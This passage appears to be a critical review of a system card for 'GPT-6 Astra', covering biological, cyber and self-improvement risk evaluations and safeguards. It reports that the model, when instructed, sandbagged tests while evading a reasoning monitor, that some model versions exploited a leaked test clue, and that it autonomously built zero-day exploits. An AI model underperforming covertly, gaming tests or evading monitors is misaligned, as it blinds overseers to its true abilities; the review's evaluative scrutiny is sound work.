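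Leaving refused questions out of the count would give Astra 86% on the tacit-knowledge test, which is also above the threshold. SecureBio used this method in its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) to get about 61% for a later model. Of the three methods, only marking refusals as wrong puts Astra below the threshold.

Astra crossed two of the four High thresholds on raw scores and three after adjustment. In its August update for GPT-5.6, OpenAI had said that it combines biological results by majority, and two out of four is not a majority. If the same rule applied to Astra, the formal result depended on the adjustment. The adjustment probably made little practical difference. OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent System Card* shows that the company was already treating a product as High in this category in July 2025, and it did the same for all three GPT-5.6 models a year later. OpenAI seems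 very unlikely to remove the biological safeguards from a more capable model because its raw results were evenly split.

The adjustment is more of a problem when readers compare models over time. OpenAI found that Astra refused notably more often than earlier models on some of the High tests, and it attributes the very large jumps in some scores mostly to safety training. A model that refused every question would have an adjusted score of 100%, whatever it knew. A higher adjusted score can therefore mean that a model is more able, more cautious or both. Readers also need the raw score, which OpenAI gives for all four tests.

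The adjusted score is an upper bound only on what Astra could have achieved in this round of testing by answering the questions it refused. With better prompting, more time or further training, it might also have corrected some of its wrong answers. The upper bound is therefore compatible with OpenAI's description of its evaluations in general as a lower bound on what a model can do.

A helpful-only model would remove much of the guesswork because it would attempt the questions that Astra declined. OpenAI had one and reported its results on three of the four Critical tests, explaining that it trains its released models to refuse in many of the areas that Critical covers. Astra also refused often on some of the High tests, but OpenAI relied on the adjustment for those. With a helpful-only score on the tacit-knowledge test, readers would have known how many of the 16 questions the model could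 answer.

### Four tests for Critical

A model reaches the Critical level if it can help experts develop new threats or can do the whole job alone. OpenAI names creative ideation and the design of new pathogens as important obstacles to reaching it. Its four current tests are about design. In each, the model predicts the outcome of a laboratory experiment, and OpenAI can compare the prediction with the real measurements.

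The first uses adeno-associated virus (AAV), a small virus that gene therapists use to carry genes into cells. Dyno Therapeutics, a company that works on such carriers, developed the test. The model receives 5,000 variants of the virus's protein shell, with measurements of how well each one packages genetic material, and predicts the results for 1,100 others. OpenAI scores the predictions by rank correlation, where 1 means the model ranked the variants in the right order and 0 means its order was unrelated to the true one.

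The SHP2 test concerns a well-studied human protein. Velocity Bio, which runs large-scale laboratory measurements for drug discovery, supplied unpublished results for 411 mutations, each changing one of the protein's building blocks. The model is given the results for about half of the mutations and predicts the rest. The score, R², is roughly the share of the variation in the results that the predictions account for.

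For the coronavirus test, an academic group supplied unpublished measurements of how well three bat coronaviruses enter cells through the ACE2 proteins of 35 mammals. The model predicts and ranks measurements that OpenAI has held back. The experiment introduced no new mutations and used viruses that could not reproduce. OpenAI acknowledges that the test is less directly relevant to a threat than the design problem it represents.

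The last test follows phages (viruses that infect bacteria) as they evolve over 30 days alongside plasmids (small loops of DNA that bacteria carry). At each stage, the model assigns a probability to every mutation that might appear next. OpenAI scores the model by negative log-likelihood, which is lower when the model gave higher probability to the mutations that appeared.

| Test | Best score reported | Version of the model | Threshold | Origin of the threshold |
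|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAV packaging | 0.528 | Astra | 0.600 | Guidance from internal and external experts |
| SHP2 protein function | 0.40 | Astra | 0.60 | Internal discussion and a survey of 14 external experts |
| Coronavirus cell entry | 0.45 | Helpful-only | 0.75 | Internal discussion and a survey of 14 external experts |
| Phage–plasmid prediction (lower is better) | 12.58 | Helpful-only | 9.40 | A statistical baseline, internal discussion and a survey of 14 external experts |

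None of the scores crosses its threshold. AAV, the test OpenAI had skipped in its August update for GPT-5.6, comes closest. Astra scored 0.528 on it, almost the same as GPT-5.6 Sol's 0.529. Astra improved on Sol's 0.30 on SHP2 but scored slightly lower on the coronavirus test, at 0.42 against 0.43. On the phage test, Astra fell short of the threshold by 3.18. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms and averages over mutations, as is usual, this means the model gave the mutations that occurred about one twenty-fourth of the probability needed to reach the threshold.

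Where OpenAI tested both versions of the model, it reports the better score, which is the cautious choice. The helpful-only version scored 0.35 on SHP2, 0.05 below Astra, so refusals evidently didn't lower Astra's score on that test. The gap between two versions of the same model also suggests that the second decimal place means little.

These thresholds have less support than those for High. When Astra scores above 31% on the virology test, it beats a score that a strong human expert achieved, but nobody has shown that a model becomes able to help an expert design a new pathogen when its R² on SHP2 reaches 0.60. OpenAI acknowledges this, calling all four thresholds preliminary and writing for three of the tests that "setting an indicative threshold for this task is difficult". The AAV test at least has a published score for comparison, 0.288 from ESM-2, a freely available protein model.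 The threshold is about twice what this simple method achieves.

OpenAI published neither the question it asked the 14 experts it surveyed nor the range of their answers. If nearly all the answers were close to 0.60, the threshold reflects something like a professional consensus, but if they ran from 0.3 to 0.9, it is closer to a compromise, and Astra's 0.40 exceeded what some of the experts considered alarming. OpenAI also did not say whether it set the thresholds before it saw Astra's scores. Under its framework, OpenAI chooses indicative thresholds in advance, but these tests were new, and it expects to change both the methods and the thresholds as it learns more.

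A test's conditions also affect its score. In the AAV test, the model could use Python and search the web, but its computer had no graphics processors, which make it practical to train large prediction models. A well-equipped laboratory would have them. They might not have changed the result much, but a model that scores 0.528 does not need much more help to reach 0.600.

A low score is also weaker evidence if the model might be underperforming on purpose. When OpenAI instructed Astra to underperform on a multiple-choice test of dangerous knowledge, its accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. When OpenAI also told it to avoid detection, a monitor that read its written reasoning caught fewer than 11% of the deliberately wrong answers, compared with nearly all of GPT-5.6 Sol's. OpenAI concluded that it would probably be unable to reliably catch a model that was covertly underperforming. Astra was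 following instructions, so the experiment isn't evidence that it underperformed on purpose on the biological tests. But the case for rating it below Critical consists mostly of low scores, so it depends on Astra having tried to do well on those tests.

### What went wrong with two earlier tests

Before Astra, OpenAI used three tests for Critical. It kept only AAV and reported results for the other two one last time, mainly to explain their limitations.

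In the protein-binding test, the model received five similar candidate proteins and had to find the one that bound to a target. OpenAI withheld the number of binders so that the model couldn't narrow the choice without understanding the biology. But a setting in the test's software had "single_true" in its name, and some intermediate versions of the model inferred from it that there was exactly one. Picking one candidate at random would then be right 20% of the time, so the clue could have given a model two-thirds of the 30% threshold score without any knowledge of proteins.

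OpenAI found the clue by analysing transcripts of the models' work. The dataset is proprietary, and a reader who saw only the score would have had no reason to suspect a problem. OpenAI deserves credit for disclosing the flaw when it could have retired the test without comment. If any of the eight current tests has a similar flaw, readers will learn of it only if OpenAI, or an evaluator with access to the test, finds and reports it.

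Astra and the helpful-only model both scored 0.0% on this test, while GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.6%. The test covers 492 binding sites, so even guessing should have produced some correct answers. Perhaps Astra habitually chose no candidate, or more than one. OpenAI does not explain the zero, but it is unlikely to be a fair measure of what the model knew about binding. OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities*, published in November 2026, describes laboratory experiments that found evidence of binding across five targets for proteins the models had designed. Designing a binder is a different task from picking one out of five near-identical candidates, so the two results are compatible. But a reader who took the 0.0% as a sign that GPT-6 models were poor at protein design would have been wrong.

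The other retired test required the model to design DNA sequences that certain proteins would bind to strongly. Astra's designs beat those of Ledidi, a free design program, in 11.27% of cases, far below the threshold of 90%. The scoring was weak because OpenAI judged the designs by the predictions of other AI models, mainly a family called BPNet, rather than by experiments. A model could score well by matching BPNet's mistakes, and a design that would work in a real cell could lose because BPNet underestimated how strongly the proteins would bind to it.

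A month earlier, OpenAI had relied on low scores from these two tests to rate the August versions of GPT-5.6 below Critical. The clue in the protein-binding test could only have raised scores, so it doesn't undermine a low result, but the fault in the DNA test could have raised or lowered scores. OpenAI says it was working on replacements before it began testing Astra, and it had test results for Astra by 7 August, the day after the update. It therefore seems to have known that the two tests needed replacing when it used them to rate GPT-5.6.

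### From scores to a determination

A reader with all eight scores and thresholds still lacks a rule for combining them. OpenAI reports that scores exceeded the thresholds on three of the four High tests and none of the four Critical tests, and bases its conclusions on those counts. For Astra, the counts are clear enough once refusals are included. But OpenAI does not say in the card what it would have concluded if scores had exceeded the thresholds on two Critical tests, or on one by a wide margin.

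Under the majority rule from August, crossing the threshold on only one of the four tests would not be enough. This rule is sensible if the tests are imperfect measures of one skill, since their errors will partly cancel out, but less sensible if they measure different skills, any one of which could be enough to help an expert build something dangerous. The Critical tests seem more likely to measure different skills, since a model could be excellent at predicting how viruses enter cells and mediocre at packaging gene-therapy carriers.

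The count for High may also change soon. OpenAI believes that the tacit-knowledge test could be saturated, meaning that it no longer distinguishes well between models, and that TroubleshootingBench may be approaching saturation. It is considering retiring both, which would leave one High test above its threshold and one below. The Astra card doesn't explain why TroubleshootingBench should be near its ceiling when the model still got about half the answers wrong. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026), published on 30 October for its life-sciences model, still includes TroubleshootingBench, along with all four current Critical tests.

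OpenAI also gives no argument connecting the tests to the written definitions. The High threshold is about help for novices, but none of the four High tests involves a novice. They measure whether a model can answer an expert's well-formed question. A novice would first have to notice that something had gone wrong and describe it accurately, then carry out the advice by hand. Studies in which novices work in a real laboratory, some with a model's help and some without, address this more directly. OpenAI mentions earlier studies of this kind and says that more of them may change its conclusion, but it doesn't report the earlier results alongside the four scores.

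Outside specialists have made similar criticisms. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* found that automatically graded question sets made up about half of OpenAI's biological risk evaluations, and judged that such tests saturate quickly and that it is unclear what they imply about real danger. The talk *The State and the Science of AI-Bio Evals* called SecureBio's virology test "pretty limited" because it measures only single-turn conversations, and noted that GPT-4o could match the median virologist on it. OpenAI had rated GPT-4o Low in the category that then covered biological threats. Either that rating was much too low or, as seems more likely, a model can match a virologist on these questions and still be far from able to help someone make a weapon.

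OpenAI has pointed out a related gap in the science benchmarks it uses outside its preparedness work. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduces a new set of laboratory tasks and notes that benchmarks built from the selected figures in scientific papers may miss the failed experiments, ambiguous images and conflicting observations that are part of daily lab work.

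OpenAI responds to this uncertainty by treating its models as High as a precaution. It claims only that enough tests crossed their thresholds to justify acting as if Astra could help novices, not that Astra has been shown to do so. This is a good reason to add safeguards. Unnecessary safeguards would lead to some legitimate researchers being refused help, but omitting necessary ones could contribute to thousands of deaths. Epoch AI had doubts about the tests but thought that Anthropic, a rival developer, was largely justified in activating its own stricter protections under similar uncertainty. But OpenAI has now treated models as High for more than a year, and readers learn little about a particular model from a classification that almost no plausible test result would change.

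At the Critical boundary, OpenAI instead treats scores below the thresholds as grounds for not applying stricter safeguards, which is safe only if a model that fails the tests lacks the dangerous ability. OpenAI comes closest to arguing this for SHP2, where the model gets half the data and answers a narrow question. That should be easier than designing something new, so a model that does poorly on it is probably not ready for design work. The argument is reasonable, but an expert might want a model to suggest what to try or to operate specialised design software, and a model could do these things well without predicting measurements accurately. In cybersecurity, OpenAI tightened its protections when it could not rule out that Astra was Critical. For biology, it concludes that Astra does not need to be treated as Critical but does not say whether it has ruled that level out.

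The determinations in this category stayed the same for GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol in November. Mowshowitz, who writes detailed reviews of system cards, reported in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026) that results fell slightly on the High tests and improved slightly overall on the Critical tests. Mowshowitz doubted that the models deserved a Critical rating in biology but was "not so confident that they don't", and worried that they might be sandbagging.

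OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) also has evidence on parts of the Critical definition that the four prediction tests do not reach. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*, picks out three new exploratory evaluations:

- In Bio-Probe, the model estimates how likely an experiment is to support a hypothesis, using 21 unpublished results from seven academics.
- In EUREKA-Bench, it develops new methods for computational biology, and OpenAI grades their accuracy and their novelty separately.
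- In a simulation by Sequitur Research, it plans and runs what would be several weeks of laboratory work on three harmless organisms, with no human guidance after the start.

Of these, the simulation most closely matches the part of the definition about completing the whole process without people. OpenAI has not yet set a threshold for it, so even a very high score would have no stated consequence.

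OpenAI also invited two leading experts in pandemic science to try to draw dangerous ideas out of a helpful-only version of GPT-6.2 Astra. OpenAI withheld the details as a possible information hazard but published the experts' overall verdict that the model struggled to combine known concepts into creative or novel threats. According to the card, as quoted by Turner, the experts used minimal, open-ended prompts to imitate an adversary without specialised knowledge. The Critical definition, however, is about what a model can do for an expert, who would know what to ask.

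## How are cyber and self-improvement decisions explained without a fixed pass mark?

For biology, readers can see whether each score falls above or below a threshold, but the text of the GPT-6 Astra card gives no threshold for any cybersecurity test. Astra is the first model OpenAI has rated Critical, and that cybersecurity rating is the company's most serious determination so far. OpenAI based it on benchmark scores, an outside firm's tests, and trials in which its own security experts watched the model attack real software.

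A model can meet the Critical definition either by exploiting zero-days (flaws unknown to the software's makers) across many hardened systems, or by carrying out a novel attack on a hardened target from a general goal. OpenAI does not specify how many systems count as many, or which defences make a system hardened. It also does not say in the card which condition Astra met. OpenAI writes in its plain-language summary that Astra can exploit unknown flaws "across many well-protected systems" if it has the right tools and access. This is closer to the first condition, so it makes sense to judge the evidence mainly against that one.

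### From the first notice to the card

OpenAI published its first notice on 7 August, having run the evaluations over the previous few days and reached its conclusion the night before. The notice included the definition of Critical and listed the measures OpenAI was taking, such as pausing internal work with Astra that did not yet meet its new security requirements. It gave no scores and named no tests, so outsiders could not check the conclusion. Publishing without these details seems reasonable, because the notice came 27 days before the release, and waiting until OpenAI could document the finding would have left software makers and governments less time to prepare.

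On 18 August, OpenAI was still describing the evidence as preliminary. It published the first results in its 1 September preview, reporting that Astra had achieved a perfect score on a benchmark called ExploitBench, outperformed its predecessor on a newer version of the same test, and successfully attacked a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. OpenAI wrote that, "all together", its investigation had led it to conclude that Astra was Critical. It did not say which results had changed its assessment from "cannot rule out" to "meets", and readers can't work this out because it did not date the individual tests.

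OpenAI published the card two days later, with more benchmarks, the outside firm's results, and the length of the expert trials. The card also disclosed, as the preview had not, that Astra first succeeded against a build of the browser without some of the official release's protections. Astra later succeeded against the official release too, so the preview's conclusion stands. But the harder target took the model longer, which helps in judging how far past the threshold it might be.

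### What the benchmarks can show

OpenAI used six automated tests, four of them public benchmarks and two of its own making. It gives some of the scores in the text of the card, and noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, an outside commentary on the release, lists most of the others. GPT-5.6 Sol, the earlier model in the table, was rated High.

| Test | Task | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | Exploit 41 known flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript | 78.5% | 100% |
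| ExploitBench, June–August 2026 | Exploit 20 flaws in V8 that became public after Astra's knowledge cutoff | 11.5% | 39.0% |
| ExploitGym | Exploit 869 known flaws in ordinary programs, V8 and the Linux kernel | 30.3% | 42.4% |
| SEC-Bench Pro | Find 183 known flaws in two JavaScript engines | 79.1% | 85.4% |
| SRE-Bench, four attempts | Work out how 262 compiled programs function without their source code | 68.7% | 99.2% |
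| Sandbox Bench | Find and exploit flaws, nearly all of them zero-days, in 22 targets | 1 of 22 | 10 of 22 |

The 100% score on ExploitBench is less informative than it may seem, because the Critical definition is about flaws that nobody has reported, while each task gives the model a description of a flaw that the software's makers have already fixed, along with the fix. The scoring is also generous, since the model has five attempts at each flaw and gets full marks if it runs code of its own choosing in any of them. It can also earn partial credit for getting some of the way.

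OpenAI warns that contamination may have inflated the ExploitBench results, meaning that Astra may have seen these old flaws in its training data. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, then recalled a different one and exploited that instead. Exploiting a remembered flaw still takes skill, and a real attacker could use an old flaw against anyone who hadn't updated their software. But it is weak evidence that Astra can find new flaws.

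OpenAI built the newer version of the test to deal with this problem. Memory may not explain the whole drop from 100% to 39.0%, because OpenAI describes the newer result as a rate of code execution, which appears to be a stricter measure, and the newer flaws may be harder to exploit. The comparison with Sol is more informative. Sol's score fell even more steeply, and Astra scored more than three times as high as Sol on the newer flaws. During this test, Astra also found two zero-days and used them in its attacks, although the task was to exploit flaws it had already been given.

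SRE-Bench is less open to contamination because its 262 programs derive from 19 that its makers wrote privately. According to noze, Astra solved 88.0% at the first attempt and all but two within four. However, the test measures reverse engineering, which means working out what a program does from its compiled form. Attackers need this skill, but so do people who analyse malicious software, and a model could excel at it without being able to break into anything.

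Of the six, Sandbox Bench comes closest to the written definition, since all but one of its flaws are zero-days (previously unknown flaws). Astra's ten successes included four of the five runtimes (software that executes other programs) but only five of the fourteen programs for reading files. OpenAI modelled the targets on components of its own internal systems, and says it runs those components inside further layers of protection rather than relying on them alone for security. The targets are therefore real software, but not necessarily hardened in the sense of the definition.

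Without thresholds, Sol's results may be the most useful figures in the table. OpenAI judged that Sol was below Critical and that Astra had reached it, so its boundary must lie somewhere between the two sets of results. The models are only about six points apart on SEC-Bench Pro, so this test probably had little influence on the decision. OpenAI has improved the grading since the Sol card, so the new SEC-Bench Pro scores are not comparable with the ones there. On Sandbox Bench, Astra succeeded ten times as often as Sol. The change in rating therefore follows a large change in ability, but these results don't show how OpenAI would rate a model that solved five of the 22.

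OpenAI has also retired VulnLMP, which tested a model's ability to find flaws in widely used software. It had listed this test under Critical for the August version of Sol. Sol's results on the new tests now matter more because there is no longer a VulnLMP result for comparison.

### The supervised trials

OpenAI's explanation relies mostly on trials against real targets. OpenAI gave Astra the source code of a widely used browser and of an operating system's kernel (its central component), along with common research tools, access to the web, and up to 64 copies of the model working as assistants. The initial instruction stated the goal. OpenAI's experts could supervise for safety and confirm the results, but they could not share their knowledge or steer the research. OpenAI wanted to see what the model could do alone, whereas in most security research with AI, a person suggests where to look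 and stops the model when it is making no progress.

Astra found several unknown flaws in the browser and turned them into an attack that got past the browser's internal barriers. This took 29 hours against the weaker build. The experts then asked it to adapt the attack to the official release, which took another 12 hours. In the operating system, it went from an ordinary account to full control within 12 hours. OpenAI withheld the product names and technical details while the flaws might still be unpatched.

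The experts did intervene in the browser trial, by noticing the missing protections and sending the model back to work. Their help seems minor, because they set a harder goal and, as far as the description shows, gave no hint of how to reach it. Still, Astra had stopped after reaching an easier target than the real one, and a person had to spot this. An attacker without an expert might have taken the first result for the finished product.

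A more serious gap is that OpenAI does not state how many targets it tried, how often it repeated each trial, or whether any failed. It writes only that it ran "several" such evaluations on targets "including" the browser and the operating system, and describes two successes. Those successes show that Astra can do this kind of work, but the definition requires success against many hardened systems. Readers can't tell whether Astra succeeded against two targets out of two, which would be strong evidence for "many", or two out of ten, which would be weaker.

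Some outside readers accepted the conclusion anyway. *GPT-6 Astra the system card alignment and what comes next*, an outside review, ranks the Critical finding as the most convincing of the OpenAI claims it lists.

### Irregular's results

Irregular, a company that tests AI models for offensive cyber abilities, evaluated Astra before release. Its main suite, FrontierCyber, uses current, off-the-shelf software and hardware with no planted flaws, and some challenges require the model to discover a previously unknown flaw. Irregular reports in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* that Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

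| Predicted difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite (seven challenges) | 0% | 0% |

Astra found zero-days in widely used database software and in an up-to-date mobile device. It also took control of part of a common browser, but Irregular had switched off the browser's sandbox, the barrier meant to contain such an attack. Irregular noted that a complete attack would need a way through the sandbox. It concluded that Astra could pose a meaningful risk to real systems, but that its abilities "did not extend to successful attacks against fully hardened targets".

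The two companies tested Astra under different conditions, which may explain why it failed on Irregular's hardest targets while OpenAI reports an attack that escaped a browser's sandbox. In OpenAI's trials, Astra had web access, 64 assistants and up to 41 hours on one target. Irregular tested it without access to the public internet and does not state how much time or how many assistants it had for each challenge. If it had far less of either, its failure would be unsurprising. A genuine success in one company's tests is stronger evidence of the model's abilities than a failure in another's.

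Astra's failure on all seven Elite challenges makes a high success rate unlikely, but seven is also too few to rule out occasional success. If Astra had an independent one-in-five chance of solving each challenge, it would still fail all seven about 21% of the time. The difficulty labels are somewhat uncertain too, because Irregular assigned them by prediction and both models did better on Hard challenges than on Medium ones.

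"Hardened" and "fully hardened" may also mean different things. Irregular does not define its term in the article, nor does OpenAI in the card. If Irregular's term covers only systems with every available defence in place, Astra could meet OpenAI's definition while failing against all of Irregular's hardest targets.

The results are compatible, but they weaken one part of OpenAI's case. The definition combines breadth (many systems) with difficulty (hardened ones), and no published result from September shows both at once. The evidence for breadth comes from Sandbox Bench and FrontierCyber, where most of the targets Astra beat were not fully hardened, and the evidence for difficulty comes from two trials. Someone who gave more weight to Irregular's findings could reasonably have placed Astra near the top of High, which would make OpenAI's decision to treat it as Critical a cautious reading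 of the evidence. Later testing favours OpenAI's view. EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) reports that Astra also completed 11 runs against the UK AI Security Institute's simulation of a hardened corporate network.

### Why the closest evidence is the hardest to check

Outsiders can download the public benchmarks ExploitBench, ExploitGym and SEC-Bench Pro and see what their questions are like. All three cover flaws that somebody has already found. The results that bear most directly on the definition come from OpenAI's own tests, Irregular's tests and the supervised trials, and readers get only a few paragraphs describing these.

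This is partly unavoidable. A test of finding unknown flaws can't have the answer key that a benchmark needs for grading. Nobody can repeat such a test exactly, either, because the target changes once its makers fix the flaw, and a later model might know about the flaw from its training data. The trials also took a lot of experts' time, and a successful attack produces information that would be dangerous to publish.

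Access to the model is another obstacle. OpenAI notes that the cyber results in its preview reflect Daybreak Blue, a form of access for vetted defenders, and not the version that ordinary users get. OpenAI found that Astra completed 92% of requests to build a proof-of-concept exploit under Daybreak Blue, but only 2.4% with its ordinary safeguards. A researcher who ran even a public benchmark on an ordinary account would probably get a low score that reflected the safeguards more than the model's ability.

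The public therefore gets this kind of evidence mostly through accounts from people who were there. OpenAI's account shows some signs of reliability. It volunteered the contamination problem and the weaker browser build, and it printed Irregular's failures on hardened targets in its own card. The rating also led OpenAI to delay parts of Astra's development and release to strengthen its protections. However, "our first Critical model" makes a product sound impressive, so OpenAI was not acting entirely against its commercial interest.

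### AI self-improvement: five tests and one stated score

OpenAI tracks self-improvement because a model that speeds up AI research could make AI harder for people to control. A model reaches the High threshold if it helps as much as giving every researcher a very able mid-career engineer as an assistant, measured against 2024. In September, OpenAI concluded that Astra "does not reach our High threshold", which is firmer wording than it used for the Critical threshold in biology.

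The published evidence is thinner than for cybersecurity. OpenAI ran five tests, and for four of them it leaves the scores to charts.

| Test | Task | Result in the text of the card |
|---|---|---|
| Internal Research Debugging | Find and resolve 41 real bugs from OpenAI's research experiments | 78.05%, below the indicative threshold |
| KernelGen 1P | Write fast low-level code for OpenAI's own hardware | "Performs strongly" |
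| NanoGPT | Make a small language model train faster on one graphics processor | Better than GPT-5.6 Sol |
| PostTrainBench Lite | Improve small open models within five hours | None |
| MLE-Bench Revised | Solve 72 problems of the kind set in machine-learning competitions | None |

The debugging test uses bugs that took experienced researchers hours or days to fix. OpenAI considers debugging a possible early sign of research ability, because bugs waste a lot of computing time and finding them often requires searching through large amounts of code and data. The evaluation also includes six tasks where the model must rediscover misbehaviour by other models, or faults in their training environments, without being told what to look for.

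OpenAI does not give the threshold in the text of the card. Astra's score of 78.05% equals 32 of the 41 bugs. If OpenAI counts each bug as solved or unsolved, the threshold must be at least 33 bugs, or 80.5%, so Astra may have missed it by anywhere from one bug to nine. The size of the gap matters because chance alone could easily shift a score on 41 bugs by several points. The usual 95% confidence interval around Astra's result runs from about 63% to 88%. If the threshold was 80% or 85%, the test can't show with any confidence that Astra's ability was below it.

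It's also unclear what the threshold represents. OpenAI's researchers eventually solved all of these bugs, since otherwise nobody could mark the answers, but a mid-career engineer might not have. If such an engineer would typically solve 25 of the 41, Astra had already overtaken the assistant in the definition. OpenAI points out that the models still solve "only a subset" of the difficult tasks, but the same would probably be true of any single human assistant.

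The other tests help less. The NanoGPT score is the share of the original training time that the tested model saves. The best human solution scores 72.38%, which means it trains the small model in just over a quarter of the original time. A model that matched this would clearly be a strong engineer on small problems, but as OpenAI acknowledges, the test does not show that a model could plan and run training at the scale of a leading laboratory. On PostTrainBench Lite, a score of 0 means no improvement on the starting model, and 1 means matching or beating the version that its own developers had trained to follow instructions. In the text, OpenAI names no threshold for either test and does not explain how it combined the five tests.

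None of the five measures what the definition describes, the model's effect on the people who use it. OpenAI could get closer by comparing how much research its staff finish with and without the model, or by timing them on similar tasks. It evidently keeps records of how staff use its models, since another part of the card reports a simulation of Astra's behaviour on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. Such a study would be difficult because nobody at the company still works as they did in 2024, and the results might be commercially sensitive, but it would provide evidence about the effect in the definition.

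### The split between GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol

Eleven weeks later, OpenAI determined that GPT-6.2 Astra meets the High threshold for self-improvement and that GPT-6.2 Sol does not, according to the GPT-6.2 card as Mowshowitz quotes it. The two models differ only in this category, as both are rated Critical for cybersecurity and High for biology and chemistry. This difference is unsurprising because *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* presents Astra as OpenAI's model for the hardest projects and Sol as an efficient one for everyday work.

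The details of the evidence matter more when OpenAI rates two models differently than when it gives them the same rating. Both models have the same cyber rating, so a somewhat inaccurate score for either would change little. For self-improvement, OpenAI placed two models that it released together on opposite sides of the threshold, so the size of the gap between them matters, as does each model's distance from the threshold. OpenAI separates the tests behind the decision from the informational ones in the GPT-6.2 card, so readers know where to look for that gap.

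OpenAI calls GPT-6.2 Astra the first model at the High level that it is "deploying externally", which doesn't rule out an earlier High model that only its own staff used. This matters more for self-improvement than for biology, where the danger comes mostly from public access. A model speeds up OpenAI's research when the company's researchers use it, and they may have it long before customers do. A determination published at release can therefore come after much of that speedup has happened.

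OpenAI went somewhat beyond the security controls that its framework requires at this level, adding closer monitoring and checks on the model's alignment. The GPT-6.2 card also has a section on how self-improvement could lead to harm, which the September card lacked. Mowshowitz praised the company for admitting that the model had reached High "rather than dodging", but did not expect the measures to be enough if they were ever badly needed.

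### Which decision needs more published evidence?

To show that a model has reached a level, OpenAI needs sound examples of the model doing what the definition describes. The main danger is that the results overstate the model's ability because it remembered an answer, had human help or faced an easy target. OpenAI addressed each of these problems to some extent in the cyber section.

To show that a model has not reached a level, OpenAI has to argue that its tests would have detected the ability if it were there. Test results can understate a model's ability because of poor prompting, too little time or deliberate underperformance. Deliberate underperformance is a practical concern for Astra, because when OpenAI told the model to do badly on an internal set of coding tasks and avoid being caught, a monitor reading its written reasoning detected none of the sabotage. There is no sign that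 Astra did this unprompted on the self-improvement tests, but most of those tests measure coding. As in biology, wrongly concluding that a model has not reached a level is the worse mistake, because it leaves the model without protections it needs.

The second kind of decision therefore needs more published evidence than the first, but the Astra card gives less for it. For cybersecurity, OpenAI reports six benchmarks, two detailed trials and an outside firm's results. For self-improvement, it gives one score in the text without stating the threshold, and reports no outside evaluation.

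Two points can be made in OpenAI's defence. First, a mistake about self-improvement would have had limited consequences in September, because Astra's Critical cyber rating already required stricter security than a High self-improvement rating would have. Second, a "reached" determination can't be accepted merely because it is cautious. If OpenAI called every new model Critical, governments and software makers would soon learn nothing from the label. The public also needs to know the extent of a model's abilities to judge whether the safeguards are strong enough.

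But neither point explains why OpenAI left the threshold out of the text. It prints the thresholds for its biological tests, including some that it calls preliminary, and a threshold for the debugging test would reveal nothing useful to an attacker. Readers could tell whether Astra fell well short of High in September or missed it by a single bug if OpenAI published the threshold, briefly explained how it chose it, and reported how a few mid-career engineers scored on the same 41 bugs.

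## What does the public summary of a Safeguards Report contain?

Once OpenAI rates a model High or Critical, the case for releasing it depends on the protections around it. OpenAI makes that case internally in the Safeguards Report and publishes a shorter version in the system card. OpenAI says the public version for GPT-6 Astra leaves out details unsuitable for the public, such as information an attacker could use.

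### How the summaries began

OpenAI's promise to describe safeguards covers only High or Critical models. It first treated a release as High in July 2025, with ChatGPT agent, a product that browses the web and runs code for users. OpenAI had no "definitive evidence" that the product could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, but activated the safeguards as a precaution. A month later, it treated the reasoning version of GPT-5 the same way, so the promise also applied to that model's system card.

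The summaries also replaced the old scorecard's post-mitigation ratings. In the change log to version 2, OpenAI called rerunning capability tests on the safeguarded model a "flawed approach" and said it would instead assess each safeguard more thoroughly. The criticism is fair, since a model that refuses every question on a fixed test may still answer one of them if it is reworded.

OpenAI then had more safeguards to describe. In February 2026 it deployed the first model it treated as High in cybersecurity. With GPT-5.6 in July, it added activation classifiers, which monitor a model's internal activity as it writes and can interrupt an unsafe answer. It also reported that Sol's cyber safeguards blocked roughly ten times more potentially harmful activity than those of earlier models, but did not say what share of such activity they caught. For Astra, OpenAI also had to cover the danger that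 the model might do harm without anyone asking it to.

OpenAI does not publish a new summary for every release. For GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, both High in biology and cybersecurity, it refers readers to the GPT-5.6 card.

### What the internal report should hold

OpenAI lists four things in the framework that a Safeguards Report should include:

- the ways severe harm could come about, each matched to safeguards and security controls
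- details of how well those safeguards work
- an assessment of the risk that remains
- any notable limits of the information

Under the framework, OpenAI also chooses how to measure each safeguard and sets "an efficacy threshold" for it. These thresholds could serve the same purpose for safeguards as indicative thresholds do for biological tests. In the opening pages, OpenAI says the framework lays out how it will "show externally that the safeguards are sufficient", which is much more than it promises in the disclosure clause. It seems fair to judge the Astra summary by that standard.

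### The ways harm could happen

The threat models are among the better parts of the summary. For cybersecurity, OpenAI names three catastrophes it wants to prevent: an exploit that spreads by itself through a widely used system, the disruption of critical infrastructure, and an intrusion into international finance that costs billions. It also considers less direct routes to harm, such as splitting harmful work into innocent-looking pieces or taking over a trusted user's account.

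For biology, the main danger at the High level is a novice who keeps probing the model for help. OpenAI worked through three scenarios, each with a different pathogen and attacker, but withholds the details as information hazards. It is developing four more scenarios for the Critical level and held a two-day workshop with 25 scientists and biosecurity specialists to help define them.

The internal report should match each danger to its safeguards. OpenAI arranges the public summary by type of safeguard, so readers have to do most of the matching themselves. The result looks roughly like this:

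| Danger | Main protections | Test figure in the text? |
|---|---|---|
| Persistent probing for biological help | Refusals, monitors, action against accounts | For refusals |
| Exploit development by ordinary users | Refusals, monitors, restricted access | For refusals |
| Harmful work split across sessions or accounts | Automated and human review of accounts, wider monitoring of high-risk users | No |
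| Takeover of a trusted user's account | Extra account security, continued monitoring | No |
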